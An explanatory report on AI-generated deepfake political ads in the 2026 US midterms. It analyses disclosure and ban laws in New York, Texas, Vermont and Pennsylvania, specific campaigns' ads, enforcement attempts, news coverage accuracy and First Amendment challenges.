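On September 1, 2026, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted a 43-second video featuring AI copies of New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul, whom Blakeman was trying to unseat. The two introduce themselves while strolling through a sunny park, then garden, ride bikes and vaguely conspire to make the state unaffordable. A narrator calls Hochul "the political delusion pill." *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) likens the video to a commercial for prescription medicine. Small text naming Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor stays on screen throughout, but the ad never mentions AI, according to the Associated Press report *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

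New York requires a notice on any political communication that contains "materially deceptive media." The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, defines this as media that was made or altered with AI or other software and shows something that did not happen, or that happened in a significantly different way. It must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from reality by looking or listening. The sponsor must know that the media is deceptive, as a campaign that ordered the video does. New York's rule does not require intent to injure, unlike Florida's, and it applies all year, unlike Texas's.

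The "delusion pill" ad clearly meets the second and third conditions. It probably meets the first too, since Goldin says it looks at first like a typical campaign ad. Blakeman could argue that nobody mistakes a drug-commercial spoof for reality, but the statute requires the media to be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality," which seems to be more about how lifelike the people are than how plausible the plot is.

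His better argument is that the statute exempts satire and parody. "They like satire," he said of voters in a television interview that Cole quotes. The law doesn't define satire or parody, and no court had interpreted the exemption. But this ad parodies a recognizable target, and the joke works only if viewers notice that the drug commercial is fake. The ad needed a disclaimer unless it was satire, and a judge could reasonably have decided that it was.

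### A cartoon with real-sounding voices

An earlier Blakeman video may be a clearer violation, though it looks less like one. In May he posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* that showed Hochul and Mamdani at an angry town hall. Nobody would mistake the pictures for footage, but City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026) reported that the voices were AI imitations that sounded like the two officials. The imitation Mamdani calls higher utility costs "actually a good thing" because they change people's behavior, and the imitation Hochul concedes that the energy transition may cause "temporary hardship."

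A politician could plausibly have said both of those things. New York's test covers media that is visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality, so a cartoon can meet it through its soundtrack alone. The election lawyer Sarah Steiner told City & State that an average viewer could reasonably mistake the audio for real recordings set to animation, and that calling something a parody does not by itself exempt the sponsor from the law. On that reading, the cartoon needed a disclaimer more than the lifelike pill commercial did.

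The campaign's spokeswoman, Madison Spanodemos, said the video was satire and needed no disclaimer, but that the campaign had "added one anyway." The campaign had added a "Made with AI" tag to the post. The video itself still had no notice, so any copy that people downloaded and shared would have been unlabelled.

New York requires the sentence "This video has been manipulated," with "image" or "audio" substituted as needed, in letters no smaller than the ad's other text. That sentence doesn't mention AI, so an ad that fully complied with New York's law might still be unlabelled in WMP's count of ads that disclose AI use. WMP would also count an ad as labelled if it said "AI" but left out the prescribed sentence.

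Disclosure varied across Blakeman's other videos. Newsday found at least 17 with apparent AI content between January 1 and July 17. In one, an imitation Hochul says that her administration raised taxes to pay for "free healthcare for sex workers." Many of the videos had a disclosure at the end, but some did not, and the campaign did not explain the difference. Newsday cited a June 13 video of Blakeman and Hochul as basketball players at a Knicks game as one without an end notice. Gothamist noticed a small "AI" in the top right corner of Blakeman's Knicks video. If these are the same video, both reports can be right, and two careful people could code the ad differently.

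### The complaint against Blakeman

On August 10, state Democratic Party chair Jay Jacobs filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections. He alleged that Blakeman's ads manipulated Hochul's image "to say and do things that she has not" and carried the mandated disclaimer inconsistently, according to City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman's AI use* (2026). The complaint cannot have covered the "delusion pill" ad, which Blakeman posted three weeks later, although news reports that describe the ad before the complaint can give the impression that it did.

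Jacobs also argued that the board could not let a campaign draw on public matching funds while it repeatedly broke the election law. Blakeman had received millions of dollars through New York's matching funds program after suing for access. Losing that money was probably the more serious threat, because the disclosure provision sets no fine of its own and a campaign can fix a missing label in minutes. A loss of public money in the autumn could have forced Blakeman to cut a good deal of advertising.

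A spokesperson for the board declined to comment, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*. Spanodemos answered that Hochul was "desperate to distract" from taxes and utility bills. Blakeman told the Democrats to get a life. "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny," he said, according to Cruz (2026) in the New York Post article *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads*.

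That reply is a different defence from satire. If everybody knew the videos were not real, they would not be indistinguishable from reality, and the law would not cover them. The argument is fairly persuasive for the ad in which Hochul appears to rob a bank, but much less so for a cloned voice discussing energy policy. Hochul's campaign, which used no AI figures in its own ads, accused Blakeman of "straight up lying."

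There appears to have been no ruling on the August complaint before the election. In October the party filed another complaint, unrelated to AI, asking the board to withhold further matching funds over Blakeman's contribution claims. *NY Democrats ask board to halt Blakeman campaign matching funds* (2026), from the local outlet Fingerlakes1, cautions that the request was not a finding of improper payments and did not mean the state had suspended any funds.

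Two proposals for tougher rules in New York had not become law when Blakeman posted the ad in September. In January, Hochul said she would seek a ban on AI depictions of candidates within 90 days of an election, which would have covered the ad. A late-July bill, the New York State Legislature's *AN ACT to amend the election law, in relation to political communication*, would have replaced the disclosure requirement with a prohibition and removed the condition that the sponsor know the media is deceptive.

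### Deepfakes of James Talarico in Texas

Texas does not require an AI disclaimer on political ads at any time. A Texas ad can be tested only against the state's 30-day ban, which covers only videos created "with the intent to deceive." Violating the ban is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail.

Ken Paxton's campaign released its "King James" ad in early September, before the ban took effect on October 4. In the ad, a lifelike copy of Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and begins, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." He then describes six genders, calls Jesus a "radical feminist" and declares himself "a Christian who hates Christianity." Paxton appears at the end to approve the message.

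Talarico never gave this speech, but he had said parts of it. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* traces the pieces:

- He did say that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender.
- The "six genders" line comes from a 2021 legislative debate in which he discussed variations in human chromosomes.
- He did call himself a Christian who hates Christianity, but went on to say that he kept returning to the faith because of Jesus' teachings.

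Paxton's campaign took the fragments out of context, changed some of the wording and joined them into one sermon. The Advocate's detailed account mentions no AI disclaimer, and the campaign did not answer the outlet's questions about why it had used a fabricated Talarico instead of real footage. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his backers were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth." According to Rogelberg, Talarico said he had tried as a legislator to ban AI deepfakes.

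In September, "King James" was lawful under the Texas ban with or without a label. It is less clear how the ban applies to an ad that a campaign releases before the 30-day window and leaves running. The offense includes causing a deepfake to be published or distributed within the window, so buying new airtime for "King James" in mid-October would have been risky. Leaving an old post on a social media page might not count as a new act of publication. Paxton could also have argued that federal law displaces the ban in a Senate race.

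Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, ran its Talarico ads even earlier, in June. One 15-second television spot shows him in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things." The spot had no disclaimer, according to Them, a magazine covering LGBTQ+ life. The lyrics have him endorse "changing the gender of all your offspring," but Tuquero noted that in an interview that month he had opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Zelly Martin, a communication scholar at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that "a lot of the damage" will already have happened by the time the Texas ban begins.

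Texas nearly had a disclosure rule for all of these ads. In 2025 the state House passed a bill to require a notice on political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but it stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune. The Legislature's published version would have taken effect that September and exempted broadcasters, internet services and billboard owners for ads that other people paid for. Texas adopted a general AI law, but according to The Austin Chronicle, its penalties apply to developers and deployers of AI systems, which do not include a campaign that uses someone else's video generator.

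### The video of Talarico reading his own posts

The NRSC released its 85-second Talarico video in March, between the Texas primary and the late-May runoff and outside the 30-day window for either. A narrator introduces it as a "dramatic reading," and the AI Talarico reads from posts on race, religion and transgender issues that the real Talarico wrote, mostly in 2021.

The committee defended the ad as accurate. A person familiar with its thinking told CNN that these were "Talarico's real words" and that AI had only visualized them. But Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the AI-generated Talarico also admires his own posts between readings, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching," and that there is no evidence Talarico ever made those remarks. CNN's source had no comment on the additions.

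The invented self-praise matters legally because a sponsor can argue that a candidate's real posts are his own speech, but can't argue that about words made up for him. It also changes the meaning of the real posts, because a candidate who reads an old post aloud with delight seems to still stand by it.

The video did have an AI disclaimer. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for nearly the whole ad, but in small letters that are faint for most of it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed the label on first viewing. If he can miss it, many people scrolling past on a phone will too. In Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, Robert Weissman called the notice "all but invisible" and closer to an admission of wrongdoing than to transparency.

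### Whether a late or tiny notice would satisfy a statute

Paxton's primary campaign released an ad in mid-January that showed John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett. The satire notice appeared in the last few seconds as white text in what the Dallas Observer called "size 2.5 font," but it was still more than Texas law required.

Another Texas Republican, Kat Wall, used a spoken notice in a race for the state House. Her YouTube video features a cloned voice of her opponent, Representative Angelia Orr, and shows Orr alongside deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. A narrator says at the end that the ad is "a parody using AI video tools." Wall's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the campaign had safeguards, including clear disclosure and a rule that AI could be used only to make points the campaign could document.

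A researcher would probably count both ads and the NRSC's as labelled, but none of the three notices would have complied in Florida, Wisconsin or New York if those states' rules had covered the ads. Neither would the tag that Blakeman's campaign added to its cartoon.

| Ad | AI notice | Florida | Wisconsin | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornyn dancing (Paxton) | Tiny text in the final seconds | Wrong words, too late, probably too small | Wrong words, too late | Wrong words, probably too small |
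| Talarico reading posts (NRSC) | Small, mostly faint text for nearly the whole ad | Wrong words, probably too small | Wrong words, doubtful legibility | Wrong words, probably too small |
| Orr parody (Wall) | Spoken sentence at the end | No written notice | Wrong words, too late | No written notice |
| Cartoon town hall (Blakeman) | "Made with AI" on the post | Not in the ad | Not in the ad | Not in the ad |

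Paxton's notice would violate the Florida and Wisconsin laws on timing alone. New York's statute doesn't specify when a written notice must appear in a video or for how long, so a notice in the last three seconds could be lawful there if it used the prescribed sentence in large enough letters. For audio, the statute requires the sentence at both the beginning and the end.

All four sponsors would have got the wording wrong, although it is the easiest part of these laws to get right. They were not careless, since Texas prescribes no sentence and Blakeman denied that he needed one. But many of the labelled ads on WMP's list could likewise fail a strict reading of a disclaimer law.

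In Texas a notice can matter in a different way, because the ban applies only where there is intent to deceive. A sponsor who tells viewers that a scene is fake has some evidence of not intending to deceive them, and a clearer notice is stronger evidence. A narrator saying "parody" aloud helps the defence, but unreadable text may hurt it, because a prosecutor could argue that the sponsor wanted the legal benefit of a label without viewers noticing it.

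The primary ads also show how much depends on an ad's release date. Cornyn's unlabelled "show dog" video of Wesley Hunt appeared on January 21, 41 days before the March 3 primary and 11 days before the ban's 30-day window opened. Crockett's ad with the giant crowd came out on February 8, inside the window. Google's AI tool Gemini identified the crowd scene as made with Google's AI, and her campaign would not say whether it was. Although the ad ran inside the window, it was among the Texas ads least damaging to anyone else, because it exaggerated her own support and didn't fake an opponent.

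### Massachusetts, Kentucky and Michigan

Early in 2026, Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, ran an ad that used AI to imitate Governor Maura Healey's voice. State law did not require an AI disclaimer. The state's campaign finance office told WBUR (2026) that its laws did not address AI or deepfakes and only required campaigns to disclose what they spend on ads. The election laws overseen by the secretary of state's office did not cover video, audio or web ads. A state Senate bill on election misinformation had cleared one side of a joint committee by 6 to 0 in October 2025, but Massachusetts still had no rule on election day.

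A realistic imitation of Healey on New York radio would have needed the spoken words "This audio has been manipulated" at the start and end, unless it was satire. That is a substantial burden in a 30-second spot, but listeners could not easily have worked out for themselves that the audio was manipulated.

In Kentucky's Republican primary for the US House, AI attack ads targeted both Representative Thomas Massie and his challenger, Ed Gallrein. The fabricated dinner and hotel scenes of Massie are the kind of content disclaimer laws usually cover. Kentucky's law took effect in December 2025, about five months before the primary. But this was a federal race, so the state law required a disclaimer only if federal campaign finance law doesn't override it.

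Michigan's Senate race, which Goldin also covers, raises the same doubt. The candidates, Republican Mike Rogers and Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, were running in a state that restricts some deceptive deepfakes and requires disclosure. An unlabelled deepfake of El-Sayed could have been challenged under state law, whereas Talarico could not have brought such a challenge against the same ad in September. The sponsor would most likely have replied that Michigan's rules don't govern a Senate race or that the content was not deceptive enough to fall under them.

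Few of the best-known AI ads of the cycle were clear violations. No state rule applied in Massachusetts, or in Texas before October. Sponsors in Kentucky and Michigan could argue that the state had no authority over a federal race. Blakeman was running for state office in a state whose disclosure law was in force all year, but he could still argue that an exemption applied.

### What enforcement took place

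Three official matters over AI ads or videos stand out from 2026:

- The New York Democrats' complaint to the Board of Elections, filed on August 10.
- A criminal complaint in Texas by Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, reported on September 22.
- The Oregon Secretary of State's investigation of Jonathan Lockwood's online videos.

None of the three appears to have led to a fine, a prosecution or an order to take down an ad before the election. There may have been others, since complaints to state election offices are not always public. New York's Division of Election Law Enforcement, which oversees compliance with the disclosure rule, did not respond when Newsday asked whether it had investigated any violations.

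Goodwin's complaint is about two AI attack ads, according to *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026). Patrick had released one AI ad over Labor Day weekend. In it, an imitation Goodwin spoils a University of Texas football game by proposing taxes on soda, brisket and happiness, along with a "nostalgia surcharge." The ad then shows Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, demanding permits for Texas Tech fans' finger guns, and Talarico eating tofu at a Texas A&M game.

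Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that such ads make it hard for viewers to separate fact from fiction. Her race was for a state office, so Patrick could not have used the federal preemption argument. But she complained 12 days before the Texas deepfake ban took effect on October 4, and the law would not have covered the ads unless Patrick distributed them again on or after that date. He could also have argued that a happiness tax is too silly to deceive anyone, although some cities have adopted a soda tax.

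Goodwin's Democratic colleagues also alerted the University of Texas that Patrick had used its brand without written consent. A trademark owner can act at any time of year and doesn't need to prove that voters were deceived about a candidate. But the Knicks' owner, which has protected its images from politicians before, told Gothamist that it saw no trademark violation in Blakeman's post.

### Why it is slow

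New York has a fast procedure, but only candidates can use it. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in unlabelled deceptive media can ask the state's trial court to stop its distribution and seek legal costs. The case automatically gets priority on the court's calendar, and the judge must grant preliminary relief if the candidate is more likely than not to win and a workable remedy exists before the vote.

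Hochul could have used this procedure against Blakeman, but Jacobs could not, because he is a party chairman and does not appear in the videos. Mamdani probably could not either, because he was not running for office in 2026. There is no sign that Hochul sued, and in the summer Newsday described the law as still untested in court.

She would have had reasons not to sue. The statute requires the person suing to prove the use of deceptive media by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A ruling that the ads were satire would have given Blakeman a court's approval to continue. Even a successful lawsuit would have drawn more news coverage to his claims about taxes and utility bills. Dale made a similar point about the NRSC, arguing that it loses little when a deepfake causes outrage because the outrage spreads the message.

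A complaint to an agency costs the complainant less but lets officials decide when to act. Jacobs filed 85 days before the election. In that time, the board would have had to watch each video, check for a notice, decide whether it was realistic enough for the law to apply, hear the campaign's satire defence and interpret the exemption without a court ruling to guide it. An official who got this wrong in the final weeks of the race could have been accused of censoring one party's candidate.

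Blakeman's campaign was much faster, posting at least 17 videos in 198 days, or about one every 12 days. If a regulator had taken a month to rule on one of them, which would be quick, the campaign would already have posted two or three more. An order against a single video also leaves a campaign free to post the next, whereas a decision on what the satire exemption covers would apply to all of them. Neither the board nor a court appears to have made such a decision by November 3.

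Texas law makes a timely result even less likely. A prosecutor cannot bring a charge until the last 30 days before the election, and then has to prove intent to deceive beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors also have reason to be cautious because a Texas appeals court held the neighboring subsection of the same statute unconstitutional in 2023, according to the National Law Review. A conviction could come only long after the election, so a campaign that expects to win has little reason to pull an ad in October over a possible misdemeanor case the following year.

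## What news outlets told voters

Officials ruled on few, if any, of the disputed AI ads before election day, so voters who wondered whether an ad was legal mostly had to rely on the news. Outlets in Pennsylvania and Vermont addressed the question during the campaign. Pennsylvania had no election rule on AI in campaign ads. Vermont had a disclaimer law, but in September a federal judge blocked the attorney general's investigation in the law's first prominent case.

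A useful answer for voters had to distinguish unlabelled ads from unlawful ones, state races from federal ones, bans from disclaimer rules, and bills from laws in force. Headlines and one-sentence summaries matter almost as much as the articles, because many people see only these in a search result or shared link.

### A deepfake of Pennsylvania's governor

In October, the campaign of Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, released an attack ad with a deepfake of the Democratic incumbent, Josh Shapiro. A CBS News story from the Pittsburgh station KDKA was headlined "AI-generated political ads have appeared in Pennsylvania. Are these kind of ads allowed?"

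On October 27, a week before the election, the public radio station WPSU ran the headline *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads* (Roach, 2026). Roach added that "some hope to change that." The headline is accurate about election law and doesn't present a bill as a law. "Regulate" could mean either a ban or a disclaimer rule, but Pennsylvania had neither, so the ambiguity didn't mislead readers. Garrity and Shapiro were running for a state office, so federal campaign finance law didn't complicate the answer.

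Garrity had used AI against Shapiro before. In the fall of 2025, her campaign posted an AI-generated image of him in front of the Hollywood sign, according to Spotlight PA (2026). That year Doug Mastriano, a Republican state senator, posted mock magazine covers criticizing Shapiro over the state budget. Mastriano didn't confirm that the covers were AI-generated, but they had telltale signs of AI, such as indecipherable words.

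One Pennsylvania law might still have applied to the October ad. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that on July 7, 2025, Shapiro signed a bill that made deepfakes a form of digital forgery. This is probably the 2025 law that led Public Citizen to include Pennsylvania in its tracker as a state with election deepfake rules. The National Conference of State Legislatures left Pennsylvania out of its own tracker.

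A forgery law is a poor substitute for a disclaimer law because forgery generally involves passing off a fake as genuine in order to defraud or injure someone, and leaving out an AI notice would not in itself meet that definition. A prosecutor would have to show that Garrity's campaign intended people to believe the footage was real, and that a rival's loss of votes is the kind of injury the law covers. A clear label would help the campaign's defense on the first point. "Not regulated" was therefore a fair summary for voters, though "no election law covers it" would have been more exact.

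### The Pennsylvania bill that would have applied

The Pennsylvania House had already passed the change that some Pennsylvanians hoped for. House Bill 811 would have prohibited campaign ads containing an AI impersonation of a candidate if the ad's sponsor lacked the candidate's consent and intended to "unduly influence the outcome of the election," state Representative Chris Pielli, one of the bill's main sponsors, said in a statement from the Pennsylvania House Democrats. Common Cause of Pennsylvania, the technology firm Unisys and Shapiro's administration supported the bill. It went to the state Senate and had not become law by election day.

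In another statement from the Pennsylvania House Democrats, State Representative Robert Merski described a proposal to make people liable in civil court for spreading such impersonations in the 90 days before an election. He argued that the First Amendment's protection of political speech does not cover fraud. He counted 14 other states with such laws. The national total passed 14 during 2024, so legislators had probably been considering the idea for about two years when Garrity's ad appeared.

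Garrity's ad closely resembled the kind the House bill described, because it used an AI likeness of her opponent late in the campaign. The word "unduly" would have been hard to apply, since every campaign ad is meant to influence the outcome. Pielli and Merski both described the proposal as a restriction on impersonation, so readers who took it for a labelling rule like Vermont's would have misunderstood it.

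Pennsylvania's legislative sessions last two years and end in November of even-numbered years. A bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### A law on AI in other ads

Pennsylvania did enact a disclosure law for AI in advertising that month, Senate Bill 806, but it covers consumer products. The legislature passed it on October 7. According to MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026), the law requires disclosure "only in some circumstances," namely when AI material misleads consumers about the "nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services being advertised."

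The bill became law on October 22 as Act 99. It takes effect 60 days later, on December 21, according to a Japanese trade report, 久遠 (2026), *ペンシルベニア州、AI生成広告の開示義務化法が成立 違反は罰金3000ドル*. An advertiser must place a conspicuous disclosure in the same medium as the misleading content. The state attorney general or a district attorney can sue violators for a civil penalty of up to $3,000 plus costs.

The act does not seem to cover an ad like Garrity's, because a candidate is neither a good nor a service. It might cover a campaign's online shop that used AI images to misrepresent its merchandise. Even if a court interpreted "services" to include governing the state, the act would not take effect until 48 days after the election.

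Some headlines were much broader than the law. On the day it was enacted, the Pittsburgh station WPXI published *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026), whose one-sentence summary did not mention goods, services or consumers. Garrity's deepfake was in the news that same week. A viewer who saw both stories could easily have concluded that it had just become illegal to run her ad without a label.

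KDKA covered both commercial and campaign ads. The CBS News headline *Pennsylvania one of the first states to require disclosures on AI-generated ads* is reasonable for commercial ads but would be badly wrong for campaign ads, since on election day 27 states had a disclaimer option or requirement for campaign ads. Adding the word "consumer" would have prevented the confusion.

*Pennsylvania AI ads law* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the senator behind the bill, who said "consumers deserve to know" when AI creates a false impression. The law firm Loeb & Loeb questioned the law's scope in the full title of *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026), which continues, "But What Does It Actually Cover?" Six days after the election, WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at 'AI slop' in advertisements* (2026) still described open questions about what advertisers must disclose and who is responsible.

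### What Vermont's law requires

Vermont's governor signed Act 75 on March 5, 2026, and it took effect the same day. The text, the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), covers images, audio and video that a person created or intentionally manipulated with digital technology, including AI. A disclosure is necessary only if a reasonable person would see a realistic representation of one of these:

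- a political candidate, in a way that injures the candidate's reputation
- any individual, in an attempt to unduly influence an election by giving voters materially false information

A fabricated confession by a candidate would fit the first description, and a fake election official announcing the wrong voting date would fit the second. An AI-generated crowd cheering for the sponsor probably fits neither.

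The act requires a disclosure sentence telling the audience that someone used digital technology to make or alter the media, which "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur." In a video, the sentence must stay on screen from start to finish. In an audio recording, a speaker must read it at the beginning and end and, if the recording is longer than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. The audience learns from this wording that the events never happened, which they would not learn from "AI-generated" alone.

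Vermont's rule on deepfakes of candidates applies during the 90 days before an election. In 2026 that period began on May 13 for the August 11 primary and on August 5 for the November 3 general election, so the rule applied continuously from May 13 until the general election.

A knowing and intentional violation carries a fine of up to $1,000. The maximum rises to $5,000 if the violator intended to cause violence or bodily harm, $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years, and $15,000 if both apply. The attorney general or a state's attorney (a county prosecutor) can investigate and demand written answers under oath. Anyone who hides or destroys documents to avoid an investigation can be fined up to $5,000.

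The act exempts satire and parody. It also exempts stations, websites and streaming platforms paid to carry a deepfake, so the sponsor is mainly responsible for disclosure in a paid ad. *What You Need to Know* (2026), the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' guide for stations, reproduced the sentence and the realism test accurately.

The advocacy group VPIRG described the law as much broader than it was. According to its *S.23, An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections*, "any campaign media" with AI images, audio or video must carry a disclosure in the 90-day period. A voter who relied on that description could have reported a candidate for failing to disclose an AI-generated image of a sunset, which the law did not require.

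### The dumpster video

On June 7, Hank Poitras, a Brattleboro content creator known as "Planet Hank," posted an AI video about US Representative Becca Balint, a Democrat. In it, Mark Coester, one of her Republican challengers, scoops her up with an excavator outside the Vermont Statehouse and drops her into a dumpster. The video carried no AI disclaimer and had more than 30,000 views by the time Poitras sued over the state's response to it.

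*Content creator 'Planet Hank' sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe* (Robinson, 2026), published by the news site VTDigger, gives the fullest legal account of the Vermont dispute. Robinson reports that Attorney General Charity Clark's office wrote to Poitras in June because it believed the video may have violated the law. It asked whether he had made the video or only shared it, and which tools had produced it. The office offered to close the investigation if he brought the video into compliance, which probably meant adding a caption. Poitras instead filed a federal lawsuit on July 8, two days before his deadline to answer.

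Robinson's report makes most of the distinctions a reader needed. It doesn't treat the missing disclaimer as proof of a violation. Robinson describes the parody exemption, checks that June 7 was less than 90 days before the primary, and includes Poitras's argument that nobody but "a very young child or an unusually gullible person" would think the video was real. The report also explains that legislators chose disclosure over a ban to avoid limiting speech. Representative Chea Waters Evans told the House that the bill "doesn't ban anything at all."

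The report's summary of the law leaves out the requirement that the depiction look realistic to a reasonable person. That requirement gave Poitras a second defense. If the excavator scene was obviously fake, the video did not need a disclosure even if a court decided it was not satire.

Robinson also doesn't address whether a state law can govern a video about a congressional race. Balint was running for the US House, so Poitras could have argued that federal campaign finance law overrode Vermont's rule. That argument would have been hard to fit into a breaking news story, but a voter who wanted to complain about a similar ad needed to know about it.

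Seven Days, the Burlington newspaper that first reported the lawsuit, described Act 75 as a law aimed at "deceptive political advertisements." The word "deceptive" is helpful because the law doesn't cover all AI content, but "advertisements" is too narrow because the act applies to anyone who knowingly publishes covered media, paid or not. Poitras posted his video to his own social media accounts, so it would not belong on the Wesleyan Media Project's list of paid ads, even though it became Vermont's test case.

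### Vermont coverage after the ruling

By October, Vermont outlets were mostly writing about satire. Flavin (2026) reported in *Vermont's 'slopaganda' problem* that AI-generated political content, nicknamed "slopaganda," had gained traction after the "successful challenge" to the state's law. The article's main example is Flip Vermont Red, a political action committee founded in September to elect more Republicans to the State House. Its founder, Curtis Hier, got the idea when someone said they wished they could "Planet Hank" Dave Wolk, an independent candidate for the state Senate.

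Flavin notes that the committee's first Facebook post contained no AI. It was a real photograph of Ruth Hardy, a Democratic state senator, with critical text over it. Hardy and Wolk were running for state offices, so the federal argument available to Poitras would not have helped Hier. If he published a realistic and damaging deepfake of either, it would be a clearer test of Act 75 than the Balint video was, though he could still claim the satire exemption.

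Readers could take "successful challenge" to mean that Vermont no longer had a law. The September ruling blocked the attorney general's investigation of Poitras, but Act 75 was still law when people voted. It is less clear whether the attorney general would have tried to enforce it against anyone else, because the same objections could have come up again.

Flavin also overstates the Montana ruling, writing that a federal judge "struck down" the state's disclaimer law. The summary of Lutey (2026), *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, describes a narrower ruling, under which Montana could not stop one former legislator and a political committee from using AI ads in this election. Lutey's headline also makes the ruling sound as though it covered everyone. Other Montana sponsors who relied on that headline or on Flavin's phrase could have broken the law, which the judge had blocked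 only for those two parties.

Two weeks later, Seven Days published *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes* (Flanders, 2026), which concluded that candidates were using AI to make ads cheaply and had not so far tried to pass the images off as real. Act 75 does not require disclosure for obviously fake images, so most of these ads were probably lawful without it. Because the article's finding was about the ads rather than the law, readers would have had to know about this realism test to draw that conclusion themselves.

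### Reports from other states

Stefani Langehennig wrote the clearest explanation of the difference between bans and disclaimer rules, which the Kansas Press Association republished on October 2. Kansas has neither kind of law. Langehennig asks readers to imagine a fabricated video of a candidate admitting to a bribe, in a state with a deepfake law, and whether it would have to come off the air. In many states, the video could stay on the air if it carried a warning. That would probably surprise voters who assume that a deepfake law removes deepfakes.

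In Massachusetts, Axios ran an August article by Curi and Deehan under a headline about states that "ban political deepfakes," but only three states banned certain deepfakes even when they were labeled. The page's search-engine title is more accurate, since it refers to 29 other states with "AI ad rules." Both titles correctly presented the Massachusetts proposals as stalled bills. According to the summary, voters had "no AI deepfake protections," which is right about election law but leaves out defamation suits.

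Four days before the vote, Lehman (2026) reported in *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections* that several Massachusetts candidates for governor and the Legislature were using AI video, audio and photos. The headline and opening present the ads as a risk to voters without addressing whether they are legal. This avoids implying that anyone broke a law, but it also leaves out that Massachusetts had no disclaimer requirement.

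Hermani (2026) wrote *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* in response to ads that included a fist fight between candidates and a possible tractor attack. The law was in force but not new, since Michigan had enacted it in 2023. Michigan has both a prohibition and a disclosure requirement, so readers can't tell from "deepfake law" alone whether a label would have been enough.

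Connecticut's main report, *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (Roman, 2026), covered research rather than law. The public radio station WSHU and the CT Mirror both ran it on October 8. The story's Connecticut link is the ad-tracking project, which is based at Wesleyan University. The story came out a week before the project's October figures, so the latest count it could have used was September's.

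Connecticut had no law in force on AI in political ads on election day. The headline's "nationally" is accurate, but Hartford readers who learned that AI ads were spreading also needed to know that state law did not require labels on them. Without that fact, they could mistake a low national rate of labelling for widespread lawbreaking in Connecticut.

### What a voter could do with the answer

A Vermont voter could report a suspicious video to the attorney general or a state's attorney. The complaint would be more useful with a saved copy and an explanation of when and where the video was published and what it falsely showed the person saying or doing. Under Act 75, a candidate whom the video misrepresents can ask a court to take it down, but a voter cannot. The attorney general or a state's attorney can also go to court to stop a violation.

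In Pennsylvania, a complaint that Garrity's ad lacked an AI label would have failed under election law, and voters could not rely on Act 99 because it had not taken effect. Someone who saw the ad as a paid ad on Facebook or YouTube could still have reported it under the platform's disclosure rules. Asking a television station to refuse it would probably have failed if Garrity herself appeared in it, since federal law bars stations from censoring candidates' ads. Shapiro could have sued for defamation if he could prove a damaging falsehood, but viewers could not sue on his behalf.

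Connecticut voters could complain to the State Elections Enforcement Commission if an ad in a state race failed to name its sponsor, but a missing AI notice was not a violation. Officials had the power to investigate a missing "paid for by" line, and their findings might identify whom to ask about the AI.

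## Whether the Constitution allows the requirement

A sponsor that leaves out a required AI disclaimer can argue that the requirement violates the First Amendment. Federal judges have accepted versions of this argument against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. But as of December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a state may require an AI disclaimer on a political ad. The challengers' wins all came from trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other judges, and the California and Hawaii laws did more than require a disclaimer.

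### The argument against the laws

The Supreme Court gives speech about candidates and public issues more protection than other speech, including commercial advertising. So a rule that Pennsylvania can apply to a mattress company's AI images may be unconstitutional when applied to a candidate's. States don't seriously dispute that political speech gets more protection. California, for example, agreed in court that its 2024 restriction on election deepfakes had to pass the most demanding First Amendment test.

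In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors, and held that false statements don't lose protection merely because they are false. Showing that a video is fabricated would therefore not be enough to remove its protection. Government can still punish defamation and fraud, where the lie causes a particular kind of harm.

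It is less clear how much protection *Alvarez* gives a lie. Four justices applied the most demanding test and two a milder one, so no opinion had a majority. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that protecting lies as fully as true speech would be another step. "Maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake," he added. One reason they might is that a deepfake of a politician confessing to taking a bribe seems to supply evidence, whereas people who hear only an opponent's accusation may ask how the opponent knows.

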